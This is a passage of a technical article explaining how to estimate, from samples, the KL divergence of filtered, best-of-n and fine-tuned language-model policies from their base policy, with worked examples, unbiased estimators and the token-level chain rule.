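# Estimating the KL divergence of filtered or fine-tuned policies from samples

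## The policies being compared and what KL divergence says about them

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. People who train language models use it to express how much a round of training has changed a model, by comparing the probabilities that the new model gives to its outputs with those that the old model gives to the same outputs. In one common kind of training, a developer draws many outputs from a model, filters them by keeping those that pass some test, and trains the model on them. The divergence of the new model from the old one depends on how strict the filter was and how closely the training reproduced the filter's results. For language models, the developer can only estimate this divergence from samples.

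### From demonstrations to a fine-tuned model

A sequence model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and the probability of stopping after the last one. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) defines a language model as a distribution over strings, and a prompted language model as a distribution over strings given the prompt. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, a policy gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. A sequence model is a policy if the prompt is the situation and the complete output is the action. The policy's probability of output y given prompt x is written π(y | x).

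To train a model to answer questions, for example, a developer first has people write good answers to thousands of questions. These people's behaviour is the demonstration policy, πD. Presumably there is some probability that a person would give an answer in exactly the same words, but nobody knows it, and the developer has only the examples. Training a sequence model to predict the examples gives the base policy, π0. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made their starting models this way, by training GPT-3 models for two passes over human-written demonstrations.

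Next comes a grader, a program or a second model that marks each answer as a pass or a fail. Suppose that for a given question it passes 1 answer in 16, so that the acceptance rate w is 1/16. The filtered policy, πF, is the distribution that results from drawing answers from the base policy without end and discarding the failures:

πF(y | x) = π0(y | x) / w if y passes, and 0 if y fails.

Dividing by w makes the probabilities add up to one again. Every passing answer becomes 16 times as likely, so the passing answers keep their proportions to one another. If the base policy gave one passing answer three times as often as another, the filtered policy does too.

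The developer has only a finite number of samples from πF. Training on them produces the fine-tuned policy, πθ, where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes training on the samples left after removing the badly rewarded ones as cross-entropy training (training that raises the log-probability of the given examples) towards a reweighted version of the sampling distribution. With pass/fail rewards and samples from the base policy, that reweighted version is πF. Unlimited data and a flexible enough model would make πθ match πF, but in real training the two differ.

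| Policy | Can one draw samples? | Can one compute probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration policy, πD | Only by collecting more demonstrations | No |
| Base policy, π0 | Yes | Yes |
| Filtered policy, πF | Yes, at a cost of 1/w base samples each on average | Yes, once w is known |
| Fine-tuned policy, πθ | Yes | Yes |

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the procedure rejection sampling and divides it into generating completions, scoring them and fine-tuning. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, applied it to a pretrained model with no separate stage of demonstrations. He drew 192 answers to each of 100 counting problems, checked them with a program, and fine-tuned on the correct ones. In the set of mixed difficulty, 7,961 of the 19,200 answers, about 41%, remained after the check and the removal of duplicates. Only 595 of these came from the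 34 hard problems, about 9% of the answers drawn for those problems. An acceptance rate is therefore primarily a property of a single prompt, and an average over prompts can hide a wide spread.

### Definition and units

For two distributions P and Q over the same outputs, the KL divergence of P from Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)],

where the sum runs over every output y. The logarithm is positive where P gives an output more probability than Q does and negative where P gives it less. Weighting by P turns the sum into an average over outputs that P produces. This average is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree everywhere. An output that P never produces adds nothing. An output that P sometimes produces and Q never does makes the whole divergence infinite.

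With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with logarithms to base 2 it is the bit. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

A coin shows the arithmetic. Let P be a biased coin that lands heads three times in four and Q a fair coin. Then

KL(P‖Q) = 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats,

or 0.189 bits. The figure has a direct meaning as evidence. Someone who watches the biased coin, and wonders whether it is biased in this way or fair, gains on average 0.131 nats of log-odds per toss in favour of the truth. After 100 tosses that comes to about 13 nats, which corresponds to odds of several hundred thousand to one.

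In the question-answering example, every answer that πF can produce is 16 times as likely under πF as under π0. The logarithm is therefore the same for all of them, and KL(πF‖π0) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77 nats, or exactly 4 bits. In general, the KL divergence for a pass/fail filter is ln(1/w).

### The two directions

KL divergence is not symmetric. For the coins the difference is slight, since the divergence of the fair coin from the biased one is 0.144 nats and the reverse is 0.131 nats. For a model and its filtered version, one direction can be finite while the other is infinite.

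KL(πθ‖π0) is an average over the fine-tuned policy's outputs. It is large when that policy often produces outputs that are very unlikely under the base policy. If the fine-tuned policy only stops producing some of the base policy's outputs, KL(πθ‖π0) is modest, because those outputs no longer enter the average. KL(π0‖πθ) is an average over the base policy's outputs, so the dropped outputs dominate it.

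A hard filter takes this to the limit. KL(πF‖π0) is 2.77 nats, while KL(π0‖πF) is infinite, since 15 of every 16 base answers have probability zero under the filtered policy. A fine-tuned network normally leaves every output some probability, however small, so for πθ both directions are finite. They still come apart as the model approaches the filter. Suppose that the fine-tuned model still gives a failing answer a small fraction of the time, and that within the passing answers and within the failing ones it keeps the base policy's proportions:

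| Share of failing answers | KL(πθ‖π0), nats | KL(π0‖πθ), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.18 | 1.93 |
| 1% | 2.69 | 4.08 |
| 0.01% | 2.77 | 8.40 |
| 0 (the exact filter) | 2.77 | infinite |

Going from 1% failures to 0.01% hardly changes what a user of the model sees, and KL(πθ‖π0) hardly moves. KL(π0‖πθ) doubles.

Many authors call one direction "forward" and the other "reverse", but the labels cause confusion because they depend on which distribution is the reference. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a 2026 lecture, ties them to the source of the samples. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses samples from a dataset and minimises the forward divergence of the data distribution from the model. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning uses samples from the model and is a reverse divergence, KL(πθ‖π0) in the notation here. It is safer to write out both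 arguments. In the running example, the training loss falls as KL(πF‖πθ) falls, and this divergence measures the gap between the model and its target. A developer who watches only the loss learns nothing definite about KL(πθ‖π0).

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning in their experiments with language models. The direction of the KL divergence might suggest the opposite, because the forward divergence penalizes a model for missing any mode, or peak, of its target, while the reverse divergence lets it settle on a single mode. In a simplified setting with bell curves, this intuition could hold when the starting policy had one mode, but it failed when the policy had several, which the paper considers closer to the case of language models.

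### Why the divergence has to come from samples

The sum for the coin has two terms, one for each outcome, but the sum for a language model has a term for every possible output, and outputs can have any length. Even with a cap of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^500 outputs of exactly 100 tokens. Some very simple language models allow a shortcut, but as Amini and colleagues point out, the exact calculation is hard even for some finite-state models. These are far simpler than neural networks, for which nobody should expect an efficient method.

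KL divergence is an average, so it can be approximated from random samples. A Monte Carlo estimate of KL(πθ‖π0) is the average of ln [πθ(y | x) / π0(y | x)] over M independent outputs y from πθ. Both models have to score the same outputs, which have to come from the policy on the left of the divergence. With many prompts, researchers usually average over the prompts as well.

The bias of such an estimate is the difference between its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure and the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance of single repetitions from that average. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it has the same unit as the estimate. An unbiased estimator can still be far off in any one run if its variance is high, while a biased one with low variance returns nearly the same wrong number every time. The plain Monte Carlo average is unbiased,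 and its variance is the variance of a single log-ratio divided by M, so taking four times as many samples halves the standard error.

For the biased coin, each head contributes +0.405 to the average and each tail −0.693, with a standard deviation of 0.476 per toss. After ten tosses the standard error is 0.15 nats, which is more than the divergence itself. About 22% of the time, ten tosses contain so many tails that the estimate is negative, although a KL divergence never can be. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true divergence takes about 1,300 tosses.

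This difficulty does not arise for the exact filtered policy, because its log-ratio is ln 16 for every answer and so has no variance. Only the acceptance rate is uncertain. The fine-tuned model's log-ratios differ from answer to answer, and some can be very large.

### Why developers measure it

The oldest motive in this field is to limit over-optimisation. A reward model, which scores outputs in place of human judges, has errors, and a policy that maximises the learned score alone may exploit them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this standard reason for a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues measured the effect using a large "gold" reward model to stand in for human judges and smaller models trained to imitate it. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and later fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri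 and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the rise in a simplified model where true rewards follow a bell curve. In that model, a policy K nats from the base can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations of true reward, which is about 2.35 for the 2.77 nats of the 1-in-16 filter. Having only a finite number of human comparisons lowers the limit further, and beyond that point more divergence adds risk without increasing the true reward.

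KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n selection (drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score) to reach a similar degree of optimisation. They also note that a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the score, which increases the KL but not the reward, while a tiny, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal and add little KL. Some recent training recipes have dropped the KL penalty altogether; Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among them. He also shows a training run that has no KL penalty but still logs the divergence, and remarks that a very large value usually indicates a bug or a broken model.

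Divergence may also predict which models have lost earlier abilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned models on new tasks and compared the loss of earlier skills with the divergence on the new task. A quadratic function of the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in that loss in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. Their predictor is KL(π0‖π), which grows when a model abandons old outputs, so a developer cannot insert a value of KL(πθ‖π0) into their curve. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a case that fits this pattern badly, in which a model after reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier abilities than one after supervised fine-tuning alone, despite a larger divergence. They studied a single model of 3 billion parameters and measured the divergence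 on the old tasks instead of the new one. Their result is therefore weaker evidence against Shenfeld and colleagues, but it is still reason enough not to treat a low KL value as proof that old skills survived.

For filtered training, KL divergence can be used to check how strongly the filter has selected. A grader that passes 1 answer in 16 and one that passes 1 in 1,000 can both yield a dataset of 10,000 good answers, so the size of the dataset doesn't show how selective the grader was. The exact filters have KL divergences of 2.8 and 6.9 nats, respectively.

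## What a filter costs before any training

The nominal cost of a filter is KL(πF‖π0), the divergence of the exact filtered policy from the base policy. It depends only on the base policy and the filtering rule, so a developer can work it out before training anything. The fine-tuned model's divergence from the base policy may be lower or higher.

### Pass/fail filters

On a single prompt, a pass/fail filter with pass rate w makes every passing output 1/w times as likely, so the filtered policy's KL divergence from the original is ln(1/w). At w = 1/16 that is 2.77 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post about the risks of optimising a stand-in for the real goal, gives the same result for a policy that returns the first sample to fall in a chosen set. The post uses KL divergence to measure how much optimisation has taken place.

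The KL divergence a filter produces depends only on its acceptance rate, not on the length of the outputs or what the filter tests for. A filter for politeness and a filter for correct proofs both produce 2.77 nats if each passes 1 answer in 16. Halving the acceptance rate always adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The divergences from successive filters add up. If one grader passes a quarter of the answers and another passes a quarter of what is left, each contributes 1.39 nats, for a total of 2.77 nats.

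No policy that always passes can do so more cheaply. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, describe the filtered policy as the one closest to the base model among all policies that never break the constraint. The proof is short. Let P be any policy that gives only passing outputs. On those outputs π0(y) = w πF(y), so that

KL(P‖π0) = KL(P‖πF) + ln(1/w).

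The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only if P is the filtered policy itself. Suppose the base policy gives one particular passing answer with probability 1/1,000. A policy that always repeats this answer passes every time, but its KL divergence from the base policy is ln 1,000 = 6.91 nats. Any policy that always passes needs at least 2.77 of these nats, and the other 4.14 arise because this policy never gives the other passing answers.

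The filtered policy's KL divergence from π0 is exactly ln(1/w) only if the grader always gives the same verdict on the same output. Many graders are language models, and their verdicts can vary between runs. If the grader passes output y with probability a(y), the filtered policy is π0(y)a(y)/w, and its divergence is ln(1/w) plus the average of ln a(y) over the filtered outputs. That average is zero or negative, so ln(1/w) is an upper bound on the divergence. For example, suppose a grader passes half of the outputs at random, whatever they contain. The acceptance rate w is 1/2, so the bound is 0.69 nats, but the true divergence is zero because the filter has not changed the distribution.

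### Keeping the best of n

Best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs, has no fixed threshold. To find the cost, rank all the base policy's outputs by score and let u be the share of the base policy's probability that lies below a given output. If every output has a tiny probability and no two scores are equal, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a single draw. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n. The density of the best draw is the derivative, n·u^(n−1). Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, write the best-of-n policy in this way, as the base policy multiplied by n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the outputs that best-of-n selects:

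KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because the average of ln u under the density n·u^(n−1) is −1/n.

At n = 16, the formula gives a KL divergence of 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats. A filter that passes only the top sixteenth of the base policy's outputs has a divergence of 2.77 nats. Best-of-16 diverges less because it is less strict. About 36% of the time, none of its 16 draws falls in the top sixteenth, and it returns a lower-ranked output. For large n, the divergence is close to ln n − 1, so it grows very slowly. OpenAI estimated that reaching 10 nats takes an n of around 60,000, and reported that on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall.

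The two kinds of filter also differ in the win rate they achieve at a given divergence. The win rate of a policy is the probability that its output scores higher than an output of the base policy, with ties counted as half. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that a threshold filter with acceptance rate w has a win rate of 1 − w/2, while the win rate of best-of-n is at most n/(n + 1) and nearly reaches that limit when every output is improbable. In that case, best-of-16 wins about 94% of the time at 1.84 nats. A threshold filter with the same divergence accepts about 0.16 of outputs and wins 92% of the time, but needs only about six draws per accepted output. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' result that the filtered policy is the closest to the base, because that result covers only policies whose outputs always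 pass the filter.

#### Why the formula is an upper bound

For years, researchers used ln n − (n−1)/n as the exact divergence of best-of-n, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. The derivation above gave each output a single point in the ranking, but an output with probability ε takes up a stretch of width ε. If the stretch runs from a to b, best-of-n returns that output with probability b^n − a^n. This multiplies its original probability by (b^n − a^n)/(b − a), which is the average of n·u^(n−1) over the stretch. The formula uses n·u^(n−1) without averaging it, as though best-of-n could return some identical copies of an output more often than others. Averaging within a stretch can only lower the divergence, so the formula never underestimates it.

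Their smallest example is a fair coin on which one side scores 1 and the other scores 0. Best-of-n returns the bad side only if all n tosses come up bad, which has probability 1/2^n. The exact divergence is

KL = ln 2 − h(1/2^n), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| n | Chance of the bad side | Exact KL, nats | Formula, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.131 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.459 | 0.636 |
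| 16 | 1/65,536 | 0.693 | 1.835 |
| 64 | below 10^−19 | 0.693 | 3.174 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.693 | 5.909 |

With n = 2, the result is the biased coin of the previous section, which lands heads three times in four. As n grows, the policy approaches one that always returns heads, which has a KL divergence of ln 2. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, but the value given by the formula increases without limit.

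The same thing happens whenever the score is only pass or fail. Suppose that a developer draws n answers and keeps a random one of those that pass, or a random failure if none do. The kept answer passes with probability v = 1 − (1 − w)^n, and the divergence is

KL = v ln(v/w) + (1 − v) ln[(1 − v)/(1 − w)].

With w = 1/16 and n = 16, v is 0.64 and the divergence is 1.16 nats, compared with 1.84 from the formula. The divergence cannot exceed ln(1/w), or 2.77 nats, for any n.

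#### When the gap is small

The formula is accurate when n times the probability of the chosen output is far below 1. The n draws then rarely contain the same output twice, and the multiplier hardly changes across the stretch that an output takes up. Beirami and colleagues prove only that the gap between the formula and the true KL divergence is at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no output has a probability above δ. This bound is small only when n²δ is small, and it can be very loose. For 100 equally likely outputs and n = 10, it allows a gap of 1.8 nats, more than the formula's value of 1.40, but the actual gap is about 0.0004 nats. The rough condition in their conclusion, that nδ is small, describes this case much better.

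In the other direction, let ε be the probability of the highest-scoring output. Once n is far above 1/ε, best-of-n returns that output almost every time, and the divergence levels off at ln(1/ε). The gap then grows roughly as ln(nε).

Whether this matters for language models depends on the prompt. Gui and colleagues argue that the formula is almost exact in practice because a language model has an enormous number of possible responses, each improbable. That is reasonable for a request for an essay but wrong for short factual answers. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and the question "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at n of about 20. They picked their prompts by hand, so the experiment shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

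The correction does not overturn earlier comparisons that favoured best-of-n over reinforcement learning, such as that of Gao and colleagues. Those comparisons used a divergence for best-of-n that was at least as large as the true value, so its real trade-off between reward and divergence was at least as good as reported.

A developer can also select during generation by repeatedly drawing n continuations of B tokens and keeping the best. Beirami and colleagues show that the divergence of this blockwise version is at most the formula's value times the average number of blocks. For answers of 100 tokens, with n = 4 and blocks of 10 tokens, the bound is 10 × 0.64 = 6.4 nats, compared with 0.64 nats for selecting among four complete answers.

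### Estimating the cost of best-of-n from samples

The exact divergence of best-of-n requires the rank of every output, which nobody has for a language model. The probability of the output that best-of-n returned is easy to obtain, however, because the base policy can score it. Beirami and colleagues build an estimator on this number, which is written ε here:

d_n(ε) = (1 − ε)^n [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)^n] ln {[1 − (1 − ε)^n] / ε}.

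The last term is the exact contribution of an output with probability ε at the top of the ranking. The first term uses the continuous approximation for the contribution of all lower-ranked outputs. The developer runs best-of-n several times, computes d_n(ε) for each returned output and averages the results.

d_n(ε) is a proven upper bound on the divergence when ε is the probability of the highest-scoring of all possible outputs. A developer who has only samples cannot be sure of having seen that output, so the estimator uses the probability of the returned output instead. Beirami and colleagues prove that each value of this estimator lies between zero and ln n − (n−1)/n. They conjecture, but do not prove, that its average is never below the true divergence, and this held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests.

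For the fair coin, the estimator has no variance because both sides have probability 1/2. At n = 4, it gives 0.50 nats, while the exact value is 0.46 and the formula gives 0.64. At n = 16, it matches the exact value to three decimal places. For long answers, ε is tiny, so d_n(ε) and the formula are practically the same.

Rare, high-scoring outputs make the estimator noisy. One of the paper's test cases has five possible outputs. The best has probability 1/10,000, and the other four are equally likely. At n = 10,000, best-of-n finds the rare output 63% of the time. The estimator returns 8.18 nats when it does and 1.39 when it doesn't. The average estimate is 5.68, close to the true value of 5.67, while the formula gives 8.21. But both possible estimates are far from the true value, and averaging ten repetitions would still leave a standard error of about 1 nat.

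Some developers soften the selection. Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(β × score), so that a larger β favours high scores more strongly. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, study an estimator that needs only these selection probabilities, λ1 to λn. It is ln n minus their entropy, or

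ln n + Σ λi ln λi.

The estimate's average over many batches of n candidates is at least the divergence of the soft best-of-n policy. It also exceeds the divergence of the policy with unlimited candidates by less than ln 2 nats, whatever the scores. A numerical search suggested that the largest possible excess may be nearer 0.15 nats. In a test with eight possible outputs, where the true divergence could be calculated exactly, the average stayed close to it across several values of β and n.

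The estimator is less suitable for ordinary best-of-n. As β grows, one candidate takes nearly all the probability, and if the scores all differ, the estimate approaches ln n. At n = 16 this is 2.77 nats, almost a nat more than the formula gives. For a pass/fail score, one can give equal probabilities to the m passing candidates and none to the failures. The estimate then becomes −ln(m/n), minus the logarithm of the observed pass rate. The guarantees do not extend to this case, since Phan and colleagues assume that every candidate has some chance of selection. Estimates of a filter's KL divergence from the observed pass rate can be badly wrong.

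### Drawing until one passes

The obvious way to estimate ln(1/w) is to draw a fixed number N of outputs, count the m that pass, and compute −ln(m/N). The estimate is infinite if nothing passes, which happens 36% of the time when w = 1/16 and N = 16. Because this can happen for any N when w < 1, the expected value of the estimate is infinite.

Simple fixes for the infinite estimate at zero passes leave a bias. Dropping the attempts with no passes lowers the average estimate in this example to 2.43 nats, 0.34 below the true value, because the remaining attempts overstate the pass rate on average. Adding one to both the number of passes m and the number of outputs N gives −ln[(m + 1)/(N + 1)], which keeps the estimate finite but caps it at ln(N + 1). If 1 output in 1,000 passes and the developer draws 100, the true KL divergence is 6.91 nats, but the largest possible estimate is 4.62.

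van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, explain why no cleverer repair can succeed. For a fixed number of draws, the average of any estimate is a polynomial in w of degree at most N, and ln(1/w) is not a polynomial. The difficulty is also easy to see directly. A hundred failures in a row are almost equally likely whether 1 output in 10,000 passes or 1 in a million, but the costs are 9.2 and 13.8 nats.

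Changing the rule for stopping removes the bias. The developer draws outputs until one passes and records M, the number of draws including the successful one. Kim and colleagues note that the output accepted in this way has exactly the distribution πF, so the same draws supply a training example and a measurement. The estimate is the harmonic number

H_(M−1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1), with H_0 = 0.

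The estimate is zero if the first output passes, 2.08 nats if the fifth is the first to pass, and 3.32 nats if the sixteenth is.

To show that the estimate is unbiased, write the harmonic number as a sum over all k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where the term 1/k counts only if M is greater than k. M is greater than k exactly when the first k outputs all fail, which has probability (1 − w)^k. The average of the estimate is therefore

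E[H_(M−1)] = Σ (1 − w)^k / k = ln(1/w).

The last step uses the standard series −ln(1 − z) = z + z²/2 + z³/3 + …, with z = 1 − w. Van Opheusden and colleagues, who use the method to fit models of human behaviour, credit the underlying result to de Groot (1959). Beirami and colleagues apply it to filtered language models.

The variance of a single estimate is Σ (1 − w)^k / k², which is at most π²/6, or about 1.64. At w = 1/16 the standard deviation is 1.18 nats, so one run gives only a rough estimate. The average of R independent runs has a standard error of at most 1.28/√R, however rare the passes are. A stricter filter needs more draws, 1/w per run on average, but it hardly reduces the precision of each run.

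When passes are plentiful, the simple pass rate does slightly better. Suppose the developer makes 1,600 draws at w = 1/16. The pass-rate estimate has a standard error of about 0.10 nats and a bias of less than 0.01, ignoring the negligible chance that nothing passes. The average of 100 runs of the harmonic estimator, which use the same number of draws on average, has a standard error of 0.12.

Many developers want several passing answers per prompt. They can stop after r passes and estimate the KL divergence as H_(N−1) − H_(r−1), where N is the total number of draws. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) proves that this estimate is unbiased, again using de Groot's theorem. If the fourth pass comes on the sixtieth draw, the estimate is H_59 − H_3 = 2.83 nats. This method is at least as precise as averaging the estimates from r separate runs, because how the draws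 divide among the runs carries no information about w.

The method requires the developer to keep drawing until a sample passes, but in practice there is usually a cap. If nothing has passed after C draws, recording H_C gives an estimate that is too low on average, by the sum of the series' terms beyond k = C. At w = 1/16 and a cap of 16 draws, the shortfall is about 0.20 nats. The result is still usable as a lower bound, whereas the estimate from the observed pass rate is infinite when no draw passes.

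### Averaging over prompts

So far we have considered one prompt, but a real dataset has thousands, and how a developer combines their acceptance rates can change the result considerably. Suppose two prompts are equally common, an easy one on which 90% of answers pass and a hard one on which 10% pass. The KL divergence of the filtered policy from the original is ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats on the easy prompt and ln(1/0.1) = 2.303 nats on the hard one. Half of all answers pass, and nine-tenths of those come from the easy prompt.

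| Quantity | Calculation | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| Cost from the pooled acceptance rate | ln(1/0.5) | 0.69 |
| Mean cost over the original prompts | 0.5 × 0.105 + 0.5 × 2.303 | 1.20 |
| Mean cost over the surviving prompts | 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 | 0.33 |
| Shift in which prompts survive | 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) | 0.37 |

The pooled figure is the sum of the last two rows, apart from rounding. It is the divergence of the surviving prompt-answer pairs from the original pairs. More than half of it comes from easy prompts making up a larger share of the surviving pairs, rather than from a change in how the model answers.

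This holds in general. Let μ be the original distribution of prompts, w(x) the acceptance rate of prompt x and w̄ the average of w(x) over μ. The distribution of surviving prompts is μF(x) = μ(x)w(x)/w̄, and

ln(1/w̄) = E_μF[ln(1/w(x))] + KL(μF‖μ),

where E_μF is an average over the surviving prompts. To check it, rearrange the definition of μF as 1/w̄ = [μF(x)/μ(x)] × [1/w(x)], take logarithms and average over μF. Averaging over μ instead gives

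E_μ[ln(1/w(x))] = ln(1/w̄) + KL(μ‖μF).

The pooled figure therefore always lies between the two means, and all three are equal only if every prompt has the same acceptance rate. Its distances from the two means are the KL divergences, one in each direction, between the prompt distributions before and after filtering. In the example, these distances are 0.37 and 0.51 nats.

Chaudhry's filtered counting problems, from the previous section, give a rough idea of how large the KL divergence is in real data. About 41% of all answers survived the filter, which corresponds to a pooled divergence of 0.88 nats. If we split the problems into the 34 hard ones, where 9% of answers survived, and the other 66, where 58% did, the mean divergence is 1.17 nats over the original problems and 0.68 nats over the surviving answers. These figures are approximate because problems within each group differ in difficulty,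 and because the answers were counted after duplicates had been removed, which makes the acceptance rates look lower than they were.

The right average depends on which prompts the developer will use to measure the fine-tuned model. Beirami and colleagues compute the divergence separately for each prompt, then average over a chosen prompt distribution. If that distribution is the original one, the nominal divergence in the two-prompt example is 1.20 nats. If the developer measures on the training set's prompts, and that set contains whatever passed the filter, it is 0.33. Collecting the same number of passing answers for every prompt keeps the original mixture, so the figure is 1.20 on the training set as well. The pooled 0.69 matches neither, because the model does not generate the prompts. Best-of-n avoids the problem, since it keeps one answer for every prompt and the bound ln n − (n−1)/n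 is the same for all of them.

The harmonic estimator is well suited to estimating the mean KL divergence over the original prompts. Each run gives an unbiased estimate for its own prompt, so averaging one run on each of 1,000 prompts gives an unbiased estimate of the mean. The randomness of the runs contributes a standard error of at most 0.04 nats, and variation between prompts adds to this if the 1,000 are a sample. The logarithm of an observed pass rate is biased, and averaging over more prompts reduces its noise but not its bias.

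If no answer to a prompt can pass the filter, the filtered policy is undefined for that prompt, and the mean KL divergence over the original prompts is infinite. This can't be detected from the pooled pass rate, because such a prompt lowers it only slightly. Developers can report the share of prompts that yielded no passing answer, with the number of answers sampled for each, and give the mean KL divergence for the remaining prompts separately.

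## Divergence of whole sequences and sums over tokens

A filter passes or rejects a complete output, so its nominal divergence is between distributions over complete outputs. A language model gives probabilities one token at a time, and training software usually compares two models token by token. The chain rule for KL divergence relates these token-level comparisons to the divergence over complete outputs.

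### The chain rule

Let y1, …, yT be the tokens of an output, where the last is a special stop token, and let y<t be the prefix, meaning all the tokens before position t. The prompt stays fixed throughout. Each model's probability of the output is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the log-ratio of the output is a sum:

ln [πθ(y) / π0(y)] = Σ_t ln [πθ(y_t | y<t) / π0(y_t | y<t)].

The sequence-level KL is the average of the left side over outputs from πθ. To average the term for position t on the right, hold the prefix fixed and average over the next token first. Because πθ draws that token, the result is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions after that prefix:

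D(y<t) = Σ_v πθ(v | y<t) ln [πθ(v | y<t) / π0(v | y<t)],

where v runs over the whole vocabulary, including the stop token. Then average over the prefixes. Since πθ wrote those as well,

KL(πθ‖π0) = Σ_t E_πθ[D(y<t)].

Positions after the stop token add nothing to the divergence, because both models then have only one way to continue. Amini and colleagues state the theorem as a sum over all possible prefixes, weighting each by the probability that an output of the left-hand model begins with it, and cite Malagutti and colleagues (2024) for a proof. Their version covers outputs of unlimited length, as long as the average of −ln π0(y) over the fine-tuned model's outputs is finite.

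### Whose prefixes

The chain rule holds only if the prefixes are sampled from the fine-tuned policy. A two-token example shows how much this matters. The base policy picks A or B with equal probability, then heads or tails with equal probability. The fine-tuned policy picks A with probability 0.9. After A, it still picks heads or tails with equal probability, but after B it picks heads with probability 0.99.

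| Output | Base probability | Fine-tuned probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, heads | 0.25 | 0.45 | +0.588 |
| A, tails | 0.25 | 0.45 | +0.588 |
| B, heads | 0.25 | 0.099 | −0.926 |
| B, tails | 0.25 | 0.001 | −5.521 |

Weighting the log-ratios by the fine-tuned probabilities gives 0.43 nats. Adding the divergences at each token using the chain rule gives the same figure. The divergence at the first token is 0.368 nats. At the second token it is zero after A and 0.637 nats after B. The fine-tuned policy starts with B a tenth of the time, so the total is 0.368 + 0.1 × 0.637 = 0.43 nats.

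Suppose a developer instead computes the same next-token divergences along text from the base policy, which writes B half the time. The sum becomes 0.368 + 0.5 × 0.637 = 0.69 nats, almost 60% too high. It is not the divergence in the other direction either, since KL(π0‖πθ) is 1.32 nats. The sum matches neither divergence because it takes prefixes from one policy and averages over next tokens from the other.

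Using prefixes sampled from the base policy can also underestimate the divergence. If the fine-tuned policy had its strong preference for heads after A and tossed a fair coin after B, the true divergence would be 0.368 + 0.9 × 0.637 = 0.94 nats, but prefixes from the base policy would still give 0.69.

The weighting by prefixes also matters in training. A policy can lower its sequence-level KL by moving its next-token probabilities back towards the base, or by less often sampling prefixes after which it differs a lot from the base. If training can't change the policy's behaviour after B in the example, its divergence is lowest when it picks A about 65% of the time, at 0.27 nats, compared with 0.32 when it picks A half the time, as the base does. Part of the gradient of the KL divergence therefore comes from changes in how often the policy samples each prefix. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah,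 Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) points out that automatic differentiation misses this part when a developer adds the KL estimate directly to the training loss, because it cannot track how the parameters affect the sampling.

### Four quantities called "KL"

Papers and training logs use the name "KL" for at least four different quantities. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives two kinds of answer equally often. One has 20 tokens, and its next-token divergences sum to 4 nats. The other has 180 tokens, and its divergences sum to 1.8 nats.

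| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over tokens, averaged over outputs | (4 + 1.8) / 2 | 2.9 nats per output |
| Mean over all tokens pooled together | (4 + 1.8) / (20 + 180) | 0.029 nats per token |
| Mean over outputs of each output's own mean | (4/20 + 1.8/180) / 2 | 0.105 nats per token |
| Divergence at the tokens of a fixed dataset | Depends on the dataset | Undetermined |

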